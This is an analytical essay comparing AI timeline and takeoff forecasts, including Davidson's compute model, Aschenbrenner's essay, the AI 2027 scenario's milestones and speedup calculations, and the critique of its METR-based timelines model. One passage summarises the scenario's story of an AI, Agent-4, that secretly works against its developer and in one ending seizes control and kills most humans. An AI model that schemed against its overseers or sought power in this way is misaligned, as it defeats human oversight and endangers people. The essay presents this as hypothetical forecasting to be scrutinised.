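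That calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without getting in each other's way or running out of computing power for experiments. Even if they can, one doubling of software efficiency would fall far short of superintelligence. If superintelligence needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AGI, software efficiency would have to double about 13 times, unless developers also got more or better chips. Davidson acknowledges that the later doublings might be much harder and that some training runs take months, but still expects superintelligence within a year. Unlike the three-year figure, his one-year figure isn't based on an explicit estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence. It would also need to be longer if superintelligence meant outperforming a whole research field, as Genewein and colleagues require.

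Alexander changed the inputs in an interactive version of the model and could remove the explosive growth by assuming either that extra researchers add very little or that tasks AI can't do hold up all the others. He thought that either assumption would need values out of line with the real economy, but noted that an economy with 100 million AI researchers would be very unusual too. His experiment couldn't test the model's central assumption, that progress comes from scaling up and improving current methods. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI risk, think a new method could make the compute estimates irrelevant. Davidson gives only about a 6% chance that AI near the human level will make a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

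### Earlier dates from newer inputs

Davidson's forecast used Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress. In 2025 John Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's newer data and got AGI in about 2030. The updated growth rates only moved the date from 2040, the interactive model's original result, to late 2034, although Alexander presents 2030 as what the model gives once those rates are right. The rest of the change came from Crox's judgement that AI at the end of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If so, AI was much further along than Davidson had thought, and AGI would need about 5,000 times less effective compute than his best guess. Crox supported the 2.5% with tests of AI on research engineering, but conceded that it was hard to base on data.

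When Davidson lowered the median computing requirement for AGI from about 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. In his analysis of the parameters, this requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the width of the gap.

Epoch AI's own model, GATE, has a similar structure. It takes the requirement for AGI from biological anchors, divides work into tasks, and lets automation speed up research. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's date for AGI is 2034 when every parameter is set to its median.

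Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a much simpler method in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He added up the growth in computing power and the gains from better algorithms, each about half an order of magnitude a year. In his view, AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, helped by what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and more time to think. He therefore found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by then. Hundreds of millions of copies of that AI might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

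Aschenbrenner's estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year is close to Epoch AI's. The weak point in his forecast is the comparison with schoolchildren, which he used to decide how much effective compute AGI needs. GPT-4 could already write better essays than most students but couldn't do a simple office job, so its abilities didn't match those of a person of any one age. Cotra's comparison with the brain was more elaborate but had the same purpose, and we can't tell from either comparison which tasks an AI will be able to do after a given amount of training.

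| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |
| Davidson's model with Crox's inputs, 2025 | AI could automate all cognitive tasks | About 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI could do an AI researcher's job | 2027 |

Aschenbrenner's date is the earliest partly because his milestone is the easiest. An AI could do an AI researcher's job without being able to plan a plumbing repair or handle a legal case, both of which Davidson's definition requires.

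Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have predictive value, but they want independent researchers to test the models' core assumptions and compare the predictions with events. Alexander suspects that forecasters, perhaps without noticing, keep adjusting their parameters until the result matches the mood of the time. Davidson's forecast of 2043 fitted the mood of 2023, and Crox's forecast of 2030 fits that of 2025. The faster growth in effective compute has been measured, but the amount that AGI requires is still a judgement, and adjustments to that estimate would be the hardest to detect.

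## The AI 2027 scenario and its four steps to superintelligence

Davidson modelled the approach to AGI in detail but made only a rough calculation for the step from AGI to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, concentrates on that step. Its takeoff starts before AGI, when AI automates coding at a leading AI company, and passes two more milestones before superintelligence. The takeoff takes nine months in the scenario.

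### A story told month by month

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain uses each of its models, from Agent-1 to Agent-4, to help build the next one. AI 2027 measures the effect as a research speedup, which is how many times faster AI software improves than it would without AI's help.

| Date in the story | Stage | Research speedup |
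|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates some coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the top experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can't usefully contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI dominates AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

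In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. A memo leaks to the press, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model. The scenario has two endings, depending on their decision. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and by 2030 AI controls nearly everything and kills almost all humans. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, and people stay in control.

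AGI has only a small role in the scenario. In July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI when it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 that is better than its typical employee. The announcement isn't based on any test or definition. In June, OpenBrain is already described as having a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", although its best human researchers still have better judgement than the AI about what to study. The phrase is Amodei's, and under his definition the AI would have to be more skilled than those researchers.

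In AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Lifland says he wrote the scenario's first draft in early 2024. He then developed it with Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the result away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and on feedback from over 100 people.

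The website has supporting forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals that AIs might develop. Lifland says the story depended on some of these forecasts more than others. The forecast of computing power came early, and its numbers went straight into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the main events by a year or making takeoff twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two forecasts mainly explain the authors' reasoning. The similar dates in the story and the takeoff forecast therefore only weakly confirm each other, since the same people wrote both and already had a fast takeoff in mind.

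The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like from the same starting point, and to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to solve alignment. Lifland says they couldn't find a version with realistic politics, and he considers that failure one of the project's useful results.

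### The case for an improbable story

A story this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it contained only ten independent claims, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten were right would be 11%. Many of the claims are much less likely than 80%. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

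Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't produce a realistic story either. If there is a 3% chance of a dramatic surprise each month, any given month will probably pass without one, but there is a 60% chance of at least one over 30 months. Lifland thinks the scenario probably contains too few surprises.

AI 2027 describes specific events, despite the low probability that they will all happen as written, because vague claims are hard to check and easy to agree with. To describe what a government does in August 2027, the AI Futures Project had to consider what that government would know and fear by then. Readers who disagree can point to the month where the story first goes wrong, and anyone can later compare the scenario with what happened. The project compares the exercise to war games in which the American military plays out a conflict over Taiwan.

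Kokotajlo had also published a scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, covering the years up to 2026. In it he anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its mistakes, including a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen and export controls that came over a year earlier than he predicted. One successful scenario is some evidence of Kokotajlo's skill, but little evidence of how often the method works, since people tend to forget the scenarios that failed.

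Readers may mistake a single scenario for the only future its authors expect. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 was one of many possible futures, and that the real one would probably be quite different in many ways. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* instead presents five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against each. Five scenarios are better for that purpose, but a single long one leaves more room to check whether each event could plausibly lead to the next.

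### An early start and a typical takeoff

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the work began, but by publication all the authors' medians were later. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that his median for AGI was about 2031 at publication, down from the mid-2030s a year earlier. His median for the superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027, was 2030.

The AI Futures Project describes the scenario's pace of takeoff during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks, as roughly its median guess. It considers a pace up to five times faster or slower plausible, so the same progress could take from ten weeks to five years.

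This estimate assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and it should not be applied to later arrival dates. Lifland expects early arrival and fast takeoff to go together. If companies automate coding by early 2027, the task must have needed relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, which suggests that the later milestones will too. If coding were not automated until 2040, he would have reason to expect a longer takeoff.

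The AI Futures Project was also more confident about the start of takeoff than about what follows. According to its *About Us*, its tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 of the story because that is the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, governments might consider extreme measures, and the players' decisions lead to very different outcomes.

### Four milestones measured against human researchers

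The definitions come from the supporting forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set four milestones:

- **Superhuman coder (SC).** With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent completes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.
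- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** The AI can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).** The AI is "vastly better" than the best human researchers. Its lead over a SAR is twice the lead of a SAR over an AI that matches the company's median researcher. The requirements for speed and numbers still apply.
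- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** The AI has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task. The comparison is with the best and the median professional in the whole field, whereas the milestones for researchers use the staff of one company.

The first two milestones require speed and low cost as well as skill. An AI that matched the best researcher but worked at human speed, or was too expensive to run in large numbers, would not be a SAR. "30 times as fast" refers to finishing tasks, so an AI that made fewer mistakes could qualify without thinking 30 times as fast.

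AI 2027's definition of ASI is stricter than METR's, which only requires AI to be better than every skilled human. As written, it is less demanding than the definition from Genewein and colleagues, because it compares the AI with one professional at a time rather than tens of thousands working together. The difference may be small in practice. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe ASI as roughly the equivalent of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) for every cognitive task, so a company that had one could presumably run many fast copies.

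The full definition of SIAR explains "twice the lead" in two ways that don't match. It requires the AI's lead over the top researcher to be "2 doublings more" than the top researcher's lead over the median. It then describes this as a gap twice as large in log space, which would mean twice as many doublings. Suppose the top researcher is 8 times as good as the median, which is a lead of three doublings. Adding two doublings makes five, so the AI would have to be 32 times as good as the top researcher. Doubling the number of doublings makes six, so it would have to be 64 times as good.

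| Top researcher compared with the median | AI compared with the top researcher, two more doublings | AI compared with the top researcher, twice as many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 8 times | 4 times |
| 3.25 times | 13 times | 10.6 times |
| 4 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| 8 times | 32 times | 64 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland use twice as many doublings, which squares the factor. They estimate that the best researchers are 3.25 times as productive as the median when only research taste counts, and squaring this gives about 10. At 3.25 the choice between the two versions hardly matters, but it would matter a great deal in a field where the best people are far ahead of the rest.

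In either version, the threshold for superintelligence depends on how much people differ in ability. If the best translator is only 1.2 times as good as the median one, requiring twice as many doublings means a superintelligent translator would need to be just 1.44 times as good as the best. Both a spectacular lead over the best human in mathematics and a barely noticeable one in translation could then qualify as superintelligence.

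### From human-only years to months

For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the company's human researchers would need without help from AI. They assume a fixed staff and no increase in the computing power used for training, so all progress comes from better software. They then estimate the research speedup at each milestone and use it to shorten the human-only time.

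| Milestone | Research speedup | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date (80% interval) | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of 0 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
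| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

If the speedup stayed at 5 all the way from SC to SAR, 4 years of human work would take 0.8 years. But the AI improves along the way, so the speedup rises from 5 to 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially. Halfway through the work the speedup is therefore about 11, which is √5 times 5, and not 15. Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives

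T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

where T is the calendar time, H is the human-only time, a and b are the speedups at the start and end of the step, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Step | H | a to b | T from the formula | Median in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

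The first result is slightly too high because the 4-year figure excludes the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and T to 0.34 years.

The formula assumes that the speedup grows by the same factor with each equal share of the human work completed. "Exponentially" could also mean that the speedup grows by the same factor each calendar month. In that case, T would be H × ln(b/a) / (b − a), and the last two steps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years. The published medians of 0.3 and 0.16 years fit the formula's assumption much better.

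The three simulated medians add up to 0.76 years, or about nine months, but the median date for ASI is 13 months after the superhuman coder. The reason is the same as in the earlier example with waits of 1, 2 and 9 years.

Human-only time grows about fivefold from each step to the next because the authors expect research to become that much harder. Takeoff still accelerates because the speedup grows faster, tenfold between SAR and SIAR and eightfold between SIAR and ASI. If the speedup levelled off at 25 once AI matched the best human researchers, and human-only times were unchanged, the second step would take about nine months, the third almost four years, and the whole takeoff about five years.

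The interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the median date alone is a poor guide to when ASI would arrive. The upper end of the interval for the last step is a million years of human work, which would take about 1,700 calendar years even with speedups in the hundreds and thousands. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this end is probably too high, but note that software progress could conceivably slow dramatically if the computing power used for training never increased. In reality a company would keep buying chips, which should make ASI arrive earlier in some of the slowest runs. They also treat the speedups as known, although these are guesses, so the intervals are narrower than they should be.

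### How much of the 95 years is judgement

The 4-year estimate for going from SC to SAR combines four possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. They give a 25% chance that the AI only needs new training environments, which people could build in about 2 years. They also give a 30% chance that training needs much more computing power than before, and a 30% chance that there is a scientific obstacle, such as AI's need for far more data than people need. Either would take about 5 years to overcome. They chose these figures mostly by intuition, but also considered that AI researchers have overcome several comparable obstacles within the past decade.

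To get from SAR to SIAR, AI 2027 uses a rule like Davidson's, in which each doubling of all the research ever done improves AI by a constant factor. It assumes that the field will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches the company's median researcher. Reaching SAR takes another 5 years' worth, so the total grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large in doublings, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34, which takes 19 more years' worth of research.

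The result depends heavily on the 5-year figure for reaching SAR. If that step took 10 years, the total would double from 10 to 20 and then have to double twice more, to 80, so the step to SIAR would take 60 years instead of 19.

The step from SIAR to ASI has two parts, which AI 2027 measures in jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. First, the AI has to go from beating one company's researchers by the required margin to beating a whole field's, which AI 2027 guesses is slightly less than one jump. Second, it has to extend its superiority from AI research to every other cognitive task, which AI 2027 puts at about half a jump. The total is about 1.25 jumps, raised to 1.5 to allow for changing returns to research. Each jump multiplies the total research by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps multiply it by about 3.4, from 34 years to 114, an increase of 80 years. The simulation, which draws the inputs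 from ranges, gives a median increase of 95 years.

The number of jumps is almost entirely a guess, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. Across that interval, with everything else unchanged, the human-only time would range from 9 years to nearly 15,000 years.

The half jump matters especially for the difference between an AI that excels at AI research and one that excels at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most skills to transfer once an AI is extremely good at research, so they make this part small. At the model's speedups, it adds only three or four weeks to takeoff. A reader who thinks law, medicine or politics requires long real-world experience would choose a much larger number, and the calculation cannot determine who is right.

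In the AXRP interview, Lifland calls the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. He and Kokotajlo added a note to the forecast in December 2025 saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### Where the speedups come from

The speedups have slightly more evidence. A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide which to run next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore look for ways fast coding could save computing power. For example, a company could give all its chips to its most important project for a few days, run smaller experiments, or stop failing ones early. They multiply their guesses for these and other effects to get a speedup of 5.8 times, which they round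 down to 5.

The same method gives a speedup of 417 for SAR, which seemed too high, so AI 2027 uses surveys instead. It estimates that researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. AI 2027 then roughly halves the total, to 26, because copies of one AI may share blind spots. A second method, based on another survey, gives 24, and AI 2027 settles on 25.

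These surveys were very small. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at leading companies relies more on computing power. Without the adjustment, the factor of 7 would have been 14, so in this case their judgement made the forecast takeoff slower. The second survey had five respondents. The factor of 2.5 for researcher quality comes from eight of the authors' friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

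The speedups for SIAR and ASI are extrapolations beyond the human range. The same eight people supplied the estimate that a company whose researchers all had the best research taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with median taste. A SIAR is two such jumps above a SAR, which multiplies the SAR's speedup of 25 by about 10. For ASI, AI 2027 multiplies by another 8. It argues that the gains from better taste show no sign of shrinking near the top of the human range, so there is probably a lot of room above it. That is a reasonable basis for expecting some further speedup, but the survey isn't enough to determine whether the total would be 50 or 2,000.

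Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect better returns from research than Davidson does. Their figures imply that each doubling of total research doubles the value of an AI's work about four times, compared with 1.2 times in Davidson's more recent estimate. Davidson mainly measures how much less computation newer algorithms need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities that older methods could not reach with any amount of computation. As a comparison, they say that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would not catch up with the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years.

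Professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff. They thought the step from SC to SAR would take 0.55 years, nearly twice as long as in the AI 2027 model, and the step from SAR to SIAR a full year, more than three times as long. They estimated that humans alone would need less time for the second step, 11.5 years rather than 19, so they must have expected AI to speed up the work much less. Only three or four people took part, but their estimates are the closest thing the forecast has to an independent check.

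### The slowest step in research

Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (April 2025) that speedups this large are implausible. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. If AI speeds up everything except 1% of the work, the whole can't become more than 100 times as fast. For a speedup of 2,000, at most 0.05% of the work could stay at its old speed. Newman pointed out that besides running experiments, AI companies clean data, design tests, manage training runs and consult experts in other fields, and some of these activities will probably be hard to automate.

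Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. Suppose that implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to 2, but they argued that if AI chooses experiments that are each five times as informative, research can progress five times as fast even if each experiment takes as long as before. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but that AI development has many parts and better choices can't make up for a delay in every one of them.

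Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not co-write the scenario, gave the more effective reply. He argued that each milestone already covers the weakest relevant skill, so an AI that was brilliant at most of a researcher's job but held up by one part of it would not yet be a SAR. Newman accepted this in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, and withdrew the objection in its original form. He noted that comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland seemed to support Greenblatt's interpretation.

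By definition, a SAR would do even its weakest tasks faster than people, which raises the limit on the overall speedup. If AI did 99% of the work instantly and the last 1% at 30 times the previous speed, the limit would be 3,000 times instead of 100.

This doesn't account for delays unrelated to skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave experiment time out of their measure of how fast an AI completes tasks, so a SAR could still spend most of its time waiting for chips. To reach a speedup of 250 or 2,000 on the same chips, AI would have to get vastly more out of each experiment. To make such speedups more intuitive, one commenter imagined an AI company with only 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times as slowly as normal. It would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI, so a company with the opposite advantages should progress far faster. The comparison may not be symmetrical, though, because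 very slow researchers would leave chips idle, while very fast ones would have to wait for them.

Greenblatt's reply also implies that the early milestones are harder to reach. He thinks a SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Lifland similarly expects months-long coding projects to require much of the same vague, hard-to-check judgement as other work. Newman concluded that even a superhuman coder might have to be close to an AGI, and that he might need to allow more time for both SC and SAR. On that view, companies would have to overcome much of the difficulty of building AGI before the scenario's takeoff begins, with only weaker AI to help them.

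## The dispute over when superhuman coders arrive

AI 2027's takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and counts every later milestone from that month. If the SC comes five years later, so does superintelligence, even if the takeoff forecast is otherwise correct. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate the SC's arrival date separately in *Timelines Forecast*. Within months, a physicist published a long critique of their model, and by December 2025 the AI Futures Project had replaced it with one that put the SC about five years later.

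### METR's measurements

Both of the model's methods rely on research by METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on programming and AI research tasks. They ran AI models on the same tasks to estimate the models' 50% time horizons. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend continued and carried over to real work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

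When METR first posted the study in March 2025, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The two horizons grow at nearly the same rate. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), AI can do with 80% reliability what it could do with 50% reliability about 14 months earlier.

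The people METR timed knew the field but, as *BRIDGE* (2026) points out, had no context for the specific task. Lifland and Jurkovic mention that METR's testers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as people who knew the code. At that rate, a task that took a tester an hour would take someone who knew the code 3 to 12 minutes. The gap probably shrinks for longer projects, since a newcomer has time to learn the code.

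### Two ways to get a date

The simpler method extends the trend from 15 minutes, the best 80% horizon at the time, to estimate when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagree widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need. Lifland thinks an SC would need to handle projects that take the best programmers six months. He raises this to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work and its testers are slower than the best programmers. His 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chooses 1.5 months, partly because METR's human testers have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might overtake people at much of their coding well before its horizon reaches years. All these figures are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

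They take 4.5 months as the current doubling time, a compromise between the long-run figure of 7 months and the 3.5 months seen since 2024. They add about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. Finally, they assume AI increasingly speeds up the research, which brings the date forward.

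The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AI will match the best humans on five of these tasks, then add the time needed to get from there to an SC. The table gives their median estimates and those of FutureSearch's forecasters, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
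|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

There is much data only on the first gap and the gap for speed and cost. FutureSearch expects the shortest wait for AI to handle month-long tasks, but its estimate of how long AI will take to learn to work without ready-made feedback is three times Lifland's. It is therefore most pessimistic about the abilities that METR's tasks hardly test.

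| Median date for the SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the horizon trend | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Forecast after adjusting for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland trusts the second method more, but most of the dispute has been about the first, and especially about the shape of the curve.

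### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gives a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which the horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months, and Jurkovic gives it 50%. For "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, Lifland gives 45% and Jurkovic 40%. Both give the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. These growth patterns exclude the effect of AI speeding up research, which the model adds afterwards.

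Call the first doubling time T0 and the reduction a, so that a is 0.1 here. The doublings take T0, then (1 − a)T0, then (1 − a)²T0, and so on. The first n of them take

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving for n gives the number of doublings after time t, and the horizon is the starting horizon H0 multiplied by 2^n:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 0.1. As t approaches T0/a, the term in brackets falls to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With a T0 of 4.5 months and an a of 0.1, this happens after 45 months, in early 2029 if the count starts in April 2025. The starting horizon, H0, doesn't affect this date.

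| Time to reach the horizon from 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 16.3 | – |
| Exponential growth | 3.7 years | 6.1 years | Never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.75 years |

Lifland requires a time horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic does. This puts their dates about 2.4 years apart under exponential growth, but less than eight months apart on the faster curve. On that curve, even requiring a horizon of a billion years would add only about eight months to Lifland's date. A forecaster who is confident in the faster curve therefore has little reason to worry about how to define a superhuman coder.

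The assumed help from AI affects the forecast as much as the choice of growth curve. With Lifland's median values, the full model puts the SC in January 2027 on the faster curve and September 2028 under exponential growth. Without help from AI, the same values would give roughly summer 2028 and summer 2031.

### titotal's objections

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined both the write-up and the code. titotal considered the model's structure a bigger problem than its numbers.

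The criticism focused mainly on the faster curve. Its end date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so even an AI that could manage only nanosecond-long tasks would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the actual simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date moved only to 2035. The 10% reduction is one of the most influential numbers in the model, but Lifland and Jurkovic chose a single value for it with little explanation, while using ranges for most of their other inputs.

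titotal also found their arguments for the curve weak. One was that 2024 and 2025 had seen faster progress, which could equally be a temporary jump or the start of a new, steady exponential trend. Another was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But earlier releases make progress look faster than it is, so correcting for this would flatten the recent trend. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

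A third argument was that as tasks get longer, each further increase in length requires fewer new skills, so going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal suspected the opposite for AI trained on human text, because many short jobs have tutorials and examples, while a year-long project takes experience that few people have written down.

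The past data can't settle the dispute. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted closely. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, but endorsed none of them.

| Assumption about the horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
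|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve with Jurkovic's values, including help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, without ever becoming infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at about 10 hours | Never | Never |

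A rough check with the model's own numbers supports titotal on this point. GPT-3, released in May 2020, had an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds on METR's scale, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15 minutes in February 2025, less than five years later. If we ignore any help from AI, the faster curve would have taken 5.7 years to cover that distance, and exponential growth with a 4.5-month doubling time would have taken 3.3 years. Neither fits well, since the first is too slow and the second is too fast.

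The second method also had problems. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans, but they had to guess where the scores would level off. They chose 2.0, which was above the target of 1.5. If they had chosen 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target. titotal then discovered that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date was months before the curve's 80% range began.

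titotal's remaining complaint was about a graph. The AI 2027 website showed METR's data with a rising curve through it, and members of the team later posted new models' results on the same curve as evidence for their forecast. But the curve didn't come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, when the model used 10%, and the earliest two data points, which fitted poorly, were missing.

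### Why a horizon might have to become infinite

The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and in detail in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It conceded that it had argued badly for the faster curve, but now thought the curve deserved more than the 45% Lifland had given it.

Their main argument comes from METR's own study. Suppose an AI can do any task that human experts can do, however long, with at least 80% success. Its success rate never falls below 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

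titotal had objected that even a 1,000-year horizon would mean extraordinary power, and that an infinite one made no sense. The AI Futures Project answers that the scale is relative to people. An AI attempting a 1,000-year task may take as long as the human would, with computing power to match, so it needs to be only as good as a very patient programmer. As an illustration, the response imagines human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. If a single attempt at a task has a 2% chance of success, and they can tell when they have succeeded, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 87% of the time. The AI Futures Project still allows that the success rate might fall below 80% for extremely long tasks, which would keep the horizon finite.

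This is a good argument about where the curve ends, but the forecast depends on its shape between 15 minutes and a few months or years. Growth could stay close to exponential until AI is nearly as good as people at everything, then accelerate sharply. The AI Futures Project thinks a gradual acceleration is more likely, because long projects rely heavily on general skills such as planning, breaking down problems and noticing mistakes. An AI that gets better at these skills should improve at many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

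Lifland tested the 10% figure by intuitively estimating how hard various jumps would be, without checking what his answers would imply for the curve. His comparison of jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the last. Between weeks and years, the figure was about 30%. By his estimates, 10% was therefore too high at short horizons and too low at long ones, though he doesn't consider these guesses strong evidence. He kept the same kind of curve because he couldn't find an equally simple one that fitted better.

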